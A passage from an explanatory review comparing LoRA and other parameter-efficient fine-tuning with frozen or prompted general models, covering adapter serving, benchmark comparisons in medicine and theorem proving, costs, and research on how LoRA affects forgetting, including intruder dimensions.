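LoRA can also serve requests for different adapters in one batch, because Wx is the same calculation for every adapter. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) computes Wx for the whole batch together and then adds each request's own BAx. At rank 16 and a width of 4,096, computing BAx takes only 0.78% as many multiplications as computing Wx. The system keeps all the adapters in the machine's main memory and copies to the graphics processor only those that the current batch needs. While one batch runs, it starts loading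 the adapters for the next, based on the waiting requests. Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor this way.

Most later work has used far fewer adapters. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving many adapters and found that the median main experiment used 20, while ten systems reported a run with 1,000 or more. Servers often save the keys and values for text that many requests share, such as a long document, but those computed with one adapter are generally wrong for another, even when both use the same base model. If five adapters work on the same document, the server may have to process it five times.

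### Freezing only some of the layers

A developer can also freeze part of the network and fine-tune the rest. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) tested this in *What Would Elsa Do?* by freezing the lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that read text and output a label, and training the upper ones. Earlier research had linked the lower layers to general features of language.

Training about a quarter of the layers generally reached 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning, while training only the output layers averaged 64%. On a large set of entailment questions, the smaller BERT model scored 84.2% with every layer trained, 82.0% with the lowest nine of its twelve layers frozen and 56.4% with all twelve frozen. The exception was judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the same model's score fell from 58.3 to 47.5 with nine layers frozen. On sentiment classification, the two larger models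 improved slightly when 12 to 16 of their 24 layers were frozen.

These tests covered only the target tasks. Partial freezing doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its original abilities, because training overwrites the upper layers. The developer can recover the base model only by keeping a copy of the original upper layers, and each new task needs its own trained set. For 17 classification tasks, Houlsby and colleagues found that training the best number of upper layers for each task would take 9.9 times the storage of one BERT model, while bottleneck adapters would take 1.19 times. Training fewer layers also doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, as Kalajdzievski's runs on the top three layers showed.

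Dhole (2025), in *A Multi-Encoder Frozen-Decoder Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, froze the other end of the network. AlexaTM, an Amazon model with 511 million weights, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Dhole trained the encoder for each task and kept the decoder frozen, so that several tasks could share it. A larger AlexaTM, with 2 billion weights, had the same treatment. The scores are all on a scale from 0 to 100:

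| Task | All weights trained | Decoder frozen | Larger model, decoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants, English | 79.3 | 83.1 | 88.0 |
| The same, average of eight other languages | 43.3 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Turning a request into a formal command (MTOP) | 66 | 52 | 68 |
| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD) | 72.3 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| Describing data in English (WebNLG, ROUGE-2) | 41 | 43 | 47 |
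| Summarising news (XSum, ROUGE-2) | 17 | 15 | 16 |

The effect of freezing the decoder depended on the kind of output. It lowered the score by 14 points on MTOP, where the answers are formal structures that look nothing like the text the decoder learned from, but helped a little on WebNLG, where the answers are ordinary sentences. A frozen decoder keeps writing the way it originally learned to, which helps only if the task calls for that kind of text.

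Dhole trained the model to recognise requests in English only, and the version with a frozen decoder scored 8 to 11 points higher than the fully trained version in each of the other eight languages. Dhole attributes the difference to catastrophic forgetting in the fully trained model. But the study gives no scores from before fine-tuning, so it shows that freezing helped the new skill carry over to other languages, not that full training caused forgetting. It also doesn't include a larger model with a trained decoder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the last column comes from size alone.

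## Can a frozen model match a fine-tuned one?

Levine and colleagues at AI21 Labs thought that fine-tuned models were ahead in 2022 partly because developers had tried only very small additions to frozen ones. Soft prompts are so small that a much larger addition would still use little compute compared with running the model. They tested three larger additions on tasks that fine-tuned models dominated, and concluded that fine-tuning is often unnecessary.

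### A new soft prompt for every input

Their rival on many tasks at once was T0++, a T5 model with 11 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned on 55 datasets together. The frozen model was AI21's own J1-Large, with 7 billion weights. An ordinary soft prompt did worse than fine-tuning here, probably because the same vectors had to serve every task. Levine and colleagues therefore trained a prompt generator, which produces a different soft prompt for each input:

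1. A small frozen T5 model, with 110 million weights and a short soft prompt of its own, turns the input into a sequence of vectors.
2. A trained network condenses that sequence, whatever its length, into 400 vectors.
3. A trained matrix widens each vector to the 4,096 numbers that J1-Large expects.
4. J1-Large processes the 400 vectors together with the original input and writes the answer.

The generator has about 25 million trained parameters, compared with 1.6 million in a plain soft prompt of the same length, and it makes each request about 1% slower. It produced nearly the same soft prompt for two inputs with the same wording from one dataset, while its soft prompts for inputs from different datasets were about six times further apart.

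| Kind of task | T0++, fine-tuned | J1-Large, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 84.6 | 91.9 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Entailment | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Summaries | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Describing data in words | 57.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all datasets | 61.6 | 61.9 |

The averages are almost equal, but the frozen model did clearly worse on summaries and on describing data, where the answers are longer. The averages are close partly because the team stopped training once the frozen model's average on the development questions passed that of T0++, and then ran the final test. By then, the team had used about half of T0++'s training data, and more training might have improved the frozen model's results further.

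Freezing was also only one of several differences between J1-Large and T0++. T0++ was larger and was pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for J1-Large. J1-Large had the advantage of accepting longer inputs, although the team dropped the few training examples that were too long for T0++. They also left out a dataset on which T0++ did very badly. The result is good evidence that a frozen model can compete with a larger fine-tuned one. To measure how much performance is lost by freezing, one would have to fine-tune J1-Large itself on the same data.

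### Documents and second passes

The second design answered factual questions using documents. A retriever searches Wikipedia for about 100 short passages that may contain the answer, and a language model, the reader, writes the answer from them. Training a model on such long inputs takes a lot of computation, so fine-tuned readers usually had fewer than a billion weights. The frozen model, J1-Large, could take only about 17 passages. Levine and colleagues trained a small network, the re-ranker, to score each passage together with the question, and gave J1-Large the highest-scoring passages. This raised the share of questions whose answer was in the input from 77.2% to 80.4%, and the share that the model answered correctly from 46.6% to 48.7%.

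On the test questions of Natural Questions, a standard set, a frozen J1 model with 17 billion weights scored 51.6%. FiD, a fine-tuned reader that used the same retriever and all 100 passages, scored 51.4%. With a better retriever, the frozen model reached 53.7%, level with the best fine-tuned reader in the comparison. But the frozen model was more than 20 times larger than FiD's reader, a T5 model with 770 million weights. The experiment shows a practical advantage of freezing, since a developer can use a model too large to fine-tune. In the comparison closest in size, Retro, a fine-tuned reader with 7.5 billion weights, scored 45.5%, and the frozen 7-billion-weight J1 scored 48.8% on about 17 of the same 20 passages, without the re-ranker.

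The third design runs the frozen model twice on the same question, with no documents. With a soft prompt and a single pass, J1-Large answered 21.6% of the test questions correctly. In one two-pass version, the model wrote 16 candidate answers, then received them as input and chose an answer, which scored 23.4%. In the other, a small trained network turned the first pass's output vectors into input for the second, and the score rose to 26.0%.

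Choosing better among the sampled answers could have raised the score further. When the team sampled 64 answers per question on the development set, at least one was right for 44% of the questions. But the model was poor at picking it out, and 64 candidates gave no better final score than 16. All of these scores come from a frozen model, so they show what a second pass adds but not how a fine-tuned J1-Large would have done. They also raise the possibility of improving answers by spending more computation when a question arrives instead of during training.

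### Prompted general models

Since 2023 this has mostly become a choice between products. A hospital or a software firm can rent a general model such as GPT-4 and leave its weights alone, or use a smaller model fine-tuned for its field. The general model's developer has usually fine-tuned it heavily after pretraining, so it counts as frozen here only because nobody trains it further for the task.

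An early test came from Microsoft. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% and GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its input. The team then built a prompting procedure they called Medprompt:

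1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in the training set, and the program keeps only the cases where it reaches the right answer.
2. For each new question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the input with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

This raised GPT-4 to 90.2%. Written reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and the choice of examples and the voting each contributed 2.2. Medprompt took five model calls per question, while the procedure for Med-PaLM 2 took up to 44. Medprompt is not specific to medicine, and it helped about as much on eight other exams, including accounting and law.

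The team held back a fifth of the questions until the end and found that accuracy didn't drop on them, so they had not fitted the prompt to the test. They couldn't rule out that some of the questions were in GPT-4's pretraining data. The two models also started from different base models, so the result is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning helps a given model. It does show that a general model can do worse than a specialist with a weak prompt and better with a good one.

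### When the next general model overtakes the specialist

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) follows three of its own systems. The general model o1 had learned by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI then made o1-ioi, which had further reinforcement learning on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among many solutions, in order to enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The later general model o3 had no such procedure. These are their ratings on CodeForces, a site for programming contests:

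| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 after extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, but only 134 of those came from changing its weights. The rest came from sampling many solutions and selecting among them, which needs no change to the model. On the IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points after writing 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem. An o3 model scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360, after writing about 1,000 solutions for each whole problem.

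This comparison shows that a specialised version of one general model can fall behind the next general model within months. It does not test freezing, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1. Selection alone can also greatly improve a general model's results. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, an open general model, by grouping and ranking a very large number of its solutions, as described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*.

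Theorem proving changed in the same way during 2026. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports the January standings on PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems stated in Lean. The general model GPT-5 had solved 28 problems with ten tool calls per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2, the prover that had stopped calling tools, had solved 86 with up to 184 attempts per problem, and ByteDance's specialist Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581.

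By October, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, had solved 670 problems with GPT-5.5, in one run per problem. Their program gives a general model a Lean file to edit, compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors. When the checker rejects a proof the model submits, the program tells it to summarise what it has learned and continue. The program prescribes no plan or division of the work.

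On FATE-X, a harder set of 100 algebra problems, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 in this loop. The published score for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean proofs, is 34. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90. With a budget of under $0.30 per problem, DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 50 of 100 research conjectures whose solutions are known, the same number as Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof.

The program around the model matters a lot. With the same general model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while an earlier simple loop that made the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors solved 18. The comparisons with trained provers use those provers' published scores, and the general models are probably far larger and cost more to create, so the comparisons show which system does best today but not how fine-tuning would affect GPT-5.6. A system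 that includes AlphaProof solved one open problem, Erdős 125, on which all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts, so a specialist component may still help on the hardest problems.

### Medicine in 2026

General models lead most medical rankings too. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, without examples or special prompting. GPT-5.2 met 39.2% of the weighted criteria drawn from doctors' answers, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, met 25.6%. Baichuan M3 still beat some large general models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and may have favoured those from other GPT models.

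General models also did better than specialised ones in two other fields. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% and 24 general ones averaged 37.3%. In *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models on counselling, GPT-5.2 and other general models were well ahead of the counselling models, although the counselling models were competitive on empathy.

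Rankings like these mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of size and age. A cleaner approach is to compare a specialist with the model it was fine-tuned from. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using a win rate, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how a model does against the others across many benchmarks. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.461 and its medical version, MedGemma, scored 0.502. The versions with 4 billion weights scored 0.321 and 0.378. Medical fine-tuning helped, but the best general model in the study scored 0.663. The team had to write a lenient grading program because medical models and small models often gave the right answer in the wrong form, so a strict grader would have hidden part of the benefit.

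Fine-tuning doesn't always help, even in the field a model was tuned for. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon worse than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared several medical models with the models they were built from on the critical reading of research articles, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), further training on German medical text brought a 7-billion-weight model level with a general 24-billion-weight model on three of four benchmarks. The same training made the 24-billion-weight model worse, and the adapted models sometimes mixed languages.

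One reason for the uneven results may be that fine-tuning mainly supplies knowledge, which a developer can also put in the input. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical reviews. MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma when the models had to rely on knowledge from training, but there was no significant difference when the input included the relevant studies. Results also varied by task in *PsychiatryBench* (2025), where MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but was well behind the best of them at writing management plans.

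### Where a fine-tuned specialist still wins

A fine-tuned model's advantage is clearest when a task has a fixed set of labels, a lot of labelled data and conventions that are hard to describe. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested relation extraction, which means choosing the label that describes how two people, places or things in a text are related. On general texts, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached an average F1 score of 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66 on the same texts, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better at 0.69. F1 combines the share of true relations a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

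The general models had only a minimal prompt with no examples, and Nori and colleagues' results suggest that better prompting would narrow the gap. Christou and Tsoumakas say their result doesn't mean small models are intrinsically stronger. Their small models learned through LoRA, which kept the original weights frozen, so the result shows the benefit of training on the task, not of changing the base model.

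*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 and other frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 subcategories, and by 7.4 points on real documents. GPT-5 invented subcategories that weren't on the list. The fine-tuned model beat its own base model, properly prompted, by 8.7 points at choosing the broad category and by 29.2 points at keeping to the permitted subcategories, so most of what it learned was the format. The same kind of learning ruined mT5 for other tasks, but here the format is what the user wants. Software can restrict any model's output to a list of permitted labels, which might give a prompted general model some of that advantage without training.

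The two approaches can be combined. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that combined general language models with medical specialist models did significantly better on three clinical tasks than either kind alone.

### Learning from the input or from training

All the comparisons so far involve different models, data or amounts of work. A few experiments hold those fixed and test whether a model uses the same information better when it is in the input or trained into the weights.

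Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used invented facts that the model couldn't know from pretraining. Some described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of these people, the training data always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four.

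Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly almost every time when it had the whole dataset in its input. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing. Training on these sentences raises the probability of the description given the name, but the loss does not directly raise the probability of the name given the description. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as the completion of a training sentence, and those belonged to other people.

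The team also built a larger set of facts from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. The model might learn that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to infer that gruds are rony. In-context learning was better than fine-tuning at these inferences and at reversals. The gap was smaller than with the celebrities, because related facts in the training data gave the fine-tuned model other ways to work out the answer. Both methods did poorly when the data contained only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to.

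Expanding the training data can close much of this gap. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the data in its prompt and had it write rephrasings, reversals and logical consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as in-context learning, and often better. So the weights can hold the information in a usable form if the training text states it in enough ways. The main experiments used one model, which is now old, and the nonsense words may have affected fine-tuning and in-context learning differently.

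Fine-tuning does better on a different kind of test. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings of symbols each from an artificial grammar, either as training data or in the input. One rule of the grammar turns a hidden symbol into either "987" or "87" with equal probability. The team measured whether each model gave higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones.

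Fine-tuning was better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, though in-context learning came close in a few models. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the original. Nearly all the models did well after fine-tuning, but in-context learning varied a lot between models and improved with model size. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to unequal conditions. Some studies fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, and others used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods.

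The two experiments are reasonably consistent. Fine-tuning is good at making a model produce more of what it was trained on, while a fact is easier for the model to use in new ways when it is in the input. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical analysis, adds that the comparison depends on how much data there is. If all the data fit in the input, fine-tuning can outperform in-context learning only to the extent that the model fails to use that input fully. Once there are more data than the input can hold, in-context learning stops improving, and fine-tuning can do better if the weights or the adapter have enough capacity to store the rest.

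### What each approach costs

Fine-tuning costs more up front than using a frozen model but less per question. Suppose the accounting firm puts 50,000 tokens of rules and worked examples in front of every question, at a hypothetical price of $1 per million input tokens. That adds 5 cents per question. Providers charge less for text they have already processed, usually by a factor of ten according to Moalla and colleagues, which would cut the added cost to half a cent. If preparing the data, fine-tuning a model and testing it costs $2,000, and the two systems are equally good and otherwise cost the same to run, fine-tuning pays for itself after 40,000 questions at full price or 400,000 at the discounted price.

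When a tax rule changes, the firm edits one document for the frozen model, but it has to retrain and retest the fine-tuned one. If that happens every quarter at the same cost, the firm needs that many questions every quarter to break even. It also has to decide what to do when a better general model appears. h1 benefited from one without retraining. It needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the 100 known conjectures with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than $9 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

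Output usually costs more than input. Moalla and colleagues put the price of output at about a hundred times that of stored input, so a method that makes the model write a lot is expensive even if its prompt is short. In their comparison, the loop that rewrote whole proofs cost $17.39 per problem, with 89% of that going to output. h1 cost $9.00, with 34% going to output, because the model made small edits and the provider could reuse most of the input. Letting a model think for longer can save money. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99 of 100 problems at $5.34 each when set to reason at length, and 89 at $20.63 each when set to reason briefly, because it made many more failed attempts on the brief setting. Hard problems remain expensive, and h1's longest successful attempt ran for 95 hours.

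A specialist model can be cheaper to run. Christou and Tsoumakas's models fit on a single consumer graphics card, so private documents stay on site. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan M3 cost noticeably less per question than the general model it came from, because it wrote shorter reasoning. But running one's own model isn't always cheaper. Warner and colleagues also estimated that the best open general model in their study, run on rented hardware, cost more per question than the most economical frontier models did through their developers' services.

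## Does low-rank adaptation protect the old abilities?

Someone who sends every request to a model with a LoRA adapter attached needs that model to keep its old abilities. LoRA can change each weight matrix along only a few directions. This limit might reduce the damage to old abilities, the learning of new ones, or both.

### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used several passes over about 110,000 programming questions with answers (73 million tokens) or 395,000 mathematics questions with answers (103 million tokens). For each dataset, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for a good learning rate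 for each method.

HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, measured what the models learned about code, and the school problems of GSM8K measured what they learned about mathematics. The score for other abilities is the average of two tests of common sense and one of school science. All figures are percentages:

| Training data | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
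| Code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| | Other abilities | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| | Other abilities | 63.7 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Code instructions, 4 passes | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| | Other abilities | 65.2 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 51.2 |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 passes | GSM8K | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
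| | Other abilities | 61.6 | 60.8 | 59.9 | 59.0 |

After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model was 3.9 points ahead of the rank-256 LoRA on programming and 7.2 points behind it on other abilities. Much of the gap on other abilities arose because the LoRA had learned less. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% on programming after 4 billion tokens, when it scored 59.9% on other abilities. At nearly equal programming scores, LoRA was only 1.8 points ahead on other abilities, and it needed five times as much data to get there.

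LoRA's advantage was much larger with the code instructions. At rank 256, LoRA reached 49.8% on programming after four passes and scored 63.1% on other abilities. Full fine-tuning took eight passes to reach 49.7%, and by then its score on other abilities had fallen to 44.6%.

For mathematics, full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off than LoRA between the new task and other abilities. After training on 4 billion tokens of web pages, it scored 22.4% on GSM8K and 62.9% on other abilities. Rank-256 LoRA did best after 16 billion tokens, but its scores were still lower, at 20.3% and 62.0%. When trained on mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning reached 64.1% on GSM8K after two passes and LoRA reached 62.5% after four, while both scored 59.9% on other abilities.

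The likely reason is that the mathematics data was closer to what the model already knew. Biderman and colleagues found that the mathematical web pages are mostly English sentences, and training on them caused the least forgetting of the four datasets. Full fine-tuning on these pages did so little harm that LoRA had almost no forgetting to prevent, and its restrictions on weight updates only slowed learning. Python looks less like ordinary prose, and full fine-tuning on it did far more damage. The team cautions that results on the four datasets differ too much to show whether the two methods have fundamentally different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. All four results come from one base model.

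A fifth dataset, a general mixture of 326,000 conversations, problems and other instructions, caused little forgetting under either method. After two passes through the data, full fine-tuning had caused less forgetting than LoRA, but after six it had caused the most.

LoRA also limited forgetting better than two common ways of restraining training: weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Adding either one to full fine-tuning on the code instructions made little difference to how much the model learned or forgot, while the rank-256 LoRA learned as much and forgot less. When Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each programming problem, the LoRA models wrote more varied programs than the fully fine-tuned model, though less varied than the base model. This is a coarse measure, because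 the team counted any difference in the text as a new solution.

### How much can an adapter hold?

Thinking Machines studied when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on general instructions and worked reasoning, using ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each. High-rank LoRAs reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning did. Low-rank LoRAs kept pace for a while and then learned more slowly, with lower ranks falling behind sooner. The company explains this by the limited capacity of an adapter, which a long enough training run fills.

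This argument assumes that each weight stores about 2 bits. The loss on ordinary training text is about 0.69 nats (1 bit) per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token.

These figures fit Biderman and colleagues' results fairly well. On Llama 2 7B, a rank-256 LoRA trains about 640 million weights and could hold about 1.3 billion bits. Memorising 20 billion tokens of code would take up to 20 billion bits, about 16 times as much, and no LoRA matched full fine-tuning on that code. The code and mathematics instruction sets would take at most 73 million and 103 million bits, and rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the first and came close on the second. A rank-16 LoRA can hold about 80 million bits, so it was near its limit on both sets, and it fell short on both.

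Rank 64 fits the estimate less well. It has room for about 320 million bits, over four times what the code instructions need, but it scored 8 points below rank 256 on programming. Having enough room evidently doesn't guarantee that training will use it well. Biderman and colleagues also found that, after full fine-tuning on code, accounting for 90% of the change to a weight matrix took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA has. A change with fewer directions might work equally well, but full fine-tuning doesn't usually find one.

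Reinforcement learning requires much less capacity. If the reward only indicates whether an answer was right, each attempt provides about 1 bit of information. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 LoRA for that model has about 3 million weights, and training it achieved as much reward as full fine-tuning.

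LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and in some settings LoRA fell behind when each training step used many examples. In all of these experiments, Thinking Machines measured the reward or the loss on the new kind of data and didn't test old abilities. Its results show that LoRA can learn as much as full fine-tuning, but not whether it forgets less when it does.

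### Forgetting at equal learning

Yang and colleagues found that LoRA gave no protection when the model learned as much as it did with full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights correctly answered 549 questions it had previously got wrong, but missed 703 it had previously got right. With a rank-16 LoRA, the counts were 551 and 705.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on six text-classification tasks with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the two methods reached equivalent accuracy on each task. LoRA caused less forgetting on all six, measured by the model's loss when it predicted hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text.

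The two teams counted different things as old abilities, which may explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues tested models on old questions from the same benchmarks as the new ones, so the new answers may have interfered with closely related old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested models on ordinary text that had little to do with the target task.

How much a model forgets with LoRA also depends on the settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The highest rates didn't improve accuracy on the task, but they made the model forget more than full fine-tuning did. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an image model fine-tuned on 11 sets of photographs. The model's accuracy on its original task fell by an average of 8.8 points with a rank-32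 LoRA and 7.1 with full fine-tuning.

The scaling constant α also has a large effect on forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 2r, which makes the multiplier α/r equal to 2 at every rank, with α = 8, which makes it 1 at rank 8 and 0.03 at rank 256. The models did equally well on the target tasks, but those with α = 8 forgot much more.

Thinking Machines used α = 32 at every rank, which made its multiplier 0.125 at rank 256. No other value it tried improved learning. Biderman and colleagues found that α = 2r learned much better at high ranks. Neither result shows which value better preserves old abilities, but the Thinking Machines setting is closer to the one that forgot more in Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments. A LoRA trained that way might match full fine-tuning on the new task and still lose more of the old abilities.

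Dataset size, rank and settings explain most of the apparent conflict between these studies. With billions of tokens, or with a low rank on a smaller dataset, LoRA lacks the capacity to learn as much as full fine-tuning, which accounts for some of its better retention. When the dataset is small enough and the rank high enough, LoRA can learn as much. How much it then forgets depends on the learning rate, on α and on how different the new data is from what the model had already learned.

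### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced part of LoRA's forgetting to a few unusual directions in the changed weight matrices. They found them with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by a strength σᵢ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. The output directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the input directions. The parts with the largest σ have the most influence on the output.

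For each tuned matrix, the team used cosine similarity to compare the ten strongest output directions with every output direction of the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, almost every strong direction had a close match in the original, but after LoRA, some of the strongest resembled none of the original directions. The team called these intruder dimensions. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, the original directions span the whole space, so an intruder must be a mixture of them. An even mixture of all 4,096 has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each.

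Intruders arise because LoRA must fit its whole change into a few directions. Suppose a change has a total size of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. If it all lies in one direction, that direction has a singular value of 10, which may be close to the largest in the original matrix. If full fine-tuning spreads the change evenly over 400 directions, each has a singular value of only 0.5. Consistent with this, the Llama 2 models had intruders at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

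In the RoBERTa experiments with different learning rates, the number of intruders was strongly correlated with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was weaker in the Llama 2 models, at 0.59. Neither family showed a significant link between the number of intruders and accuracy on the target task.

A correlation alone could mean that training too hard causes both. To test for a causal effect, the team reduced the strength of the top intruder in each matrix and left everything else unchanged:

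W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The team multiplied the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix by λ, so λ = 1 leaves it unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. For a rank-256 LoRA trained on mathematics instructions, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the target task by 0.1%. For a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 also reduced forgetting by a third, with no loss of accuracy. When the team instead shrank an original direction of similar strength, forgetting increased. The intruders therefore cause some of the forgetting, but most of it remained after the strongest ones were shrunk.

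*VeFA* (2025) argues that the cosine comparison can mislead because fine-tuning may reorder the singular vectors without losing knowledge. Reordering alone wouldn't create an intruder under Shuttleworth and colleagues' definition, since they compare each tuned direction with all the original ones. But when several original directions have nearly equal strengths, a small change can mix them into directions that don't closely match any single original. The shrinking experiment is better evidence than the count of intruders because it measures how intruders affect the model.

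*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong a change must be before an intruder appears in a given layer. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers, although intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted. For changes of equal size, layers above their threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those below it. Limiting each layer's change according to its threshold reduced forgetting by 62% in the model most prone to it, without hurting performance on the target task.

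### One task after another

Separate adapters can't damage one another, but a developer may want to merge each new skill into the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues simulated this by training RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging the LoRA into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Before testing a task, they retrained its small output layer, so their scores reflect damage to the rest of the network.

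LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. After that, the LoRA models lost their earlier skills much faster than the fully fine-tuned models, and the lowest ranks lost them fastest. Each task added its own intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while full fine-tuning added almost none. The team concludes that LoRA's usual advantage can disappear over a sequence of tasks, and recommends keeping the adapters separate.

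*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a very different result for BERT, a similar model. Over a sequence of tasks, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But final average accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so the LoRA models must have learned the tasks less well initially. Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiment is the better test of forgetting after equal learning, because the two methods started at the same level.

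Rank may have little effect on forgetting when the tasks have little in common. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when the tasks changed the weights in sufficiently different directions. The gradients lay mostly along a single direction whatever the rank, so the extra capacity of higher ranks went largely unused. On real benchmarks, however, forgetting varied between ranks by 10% to 19%.

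### Adapters designed to forget less

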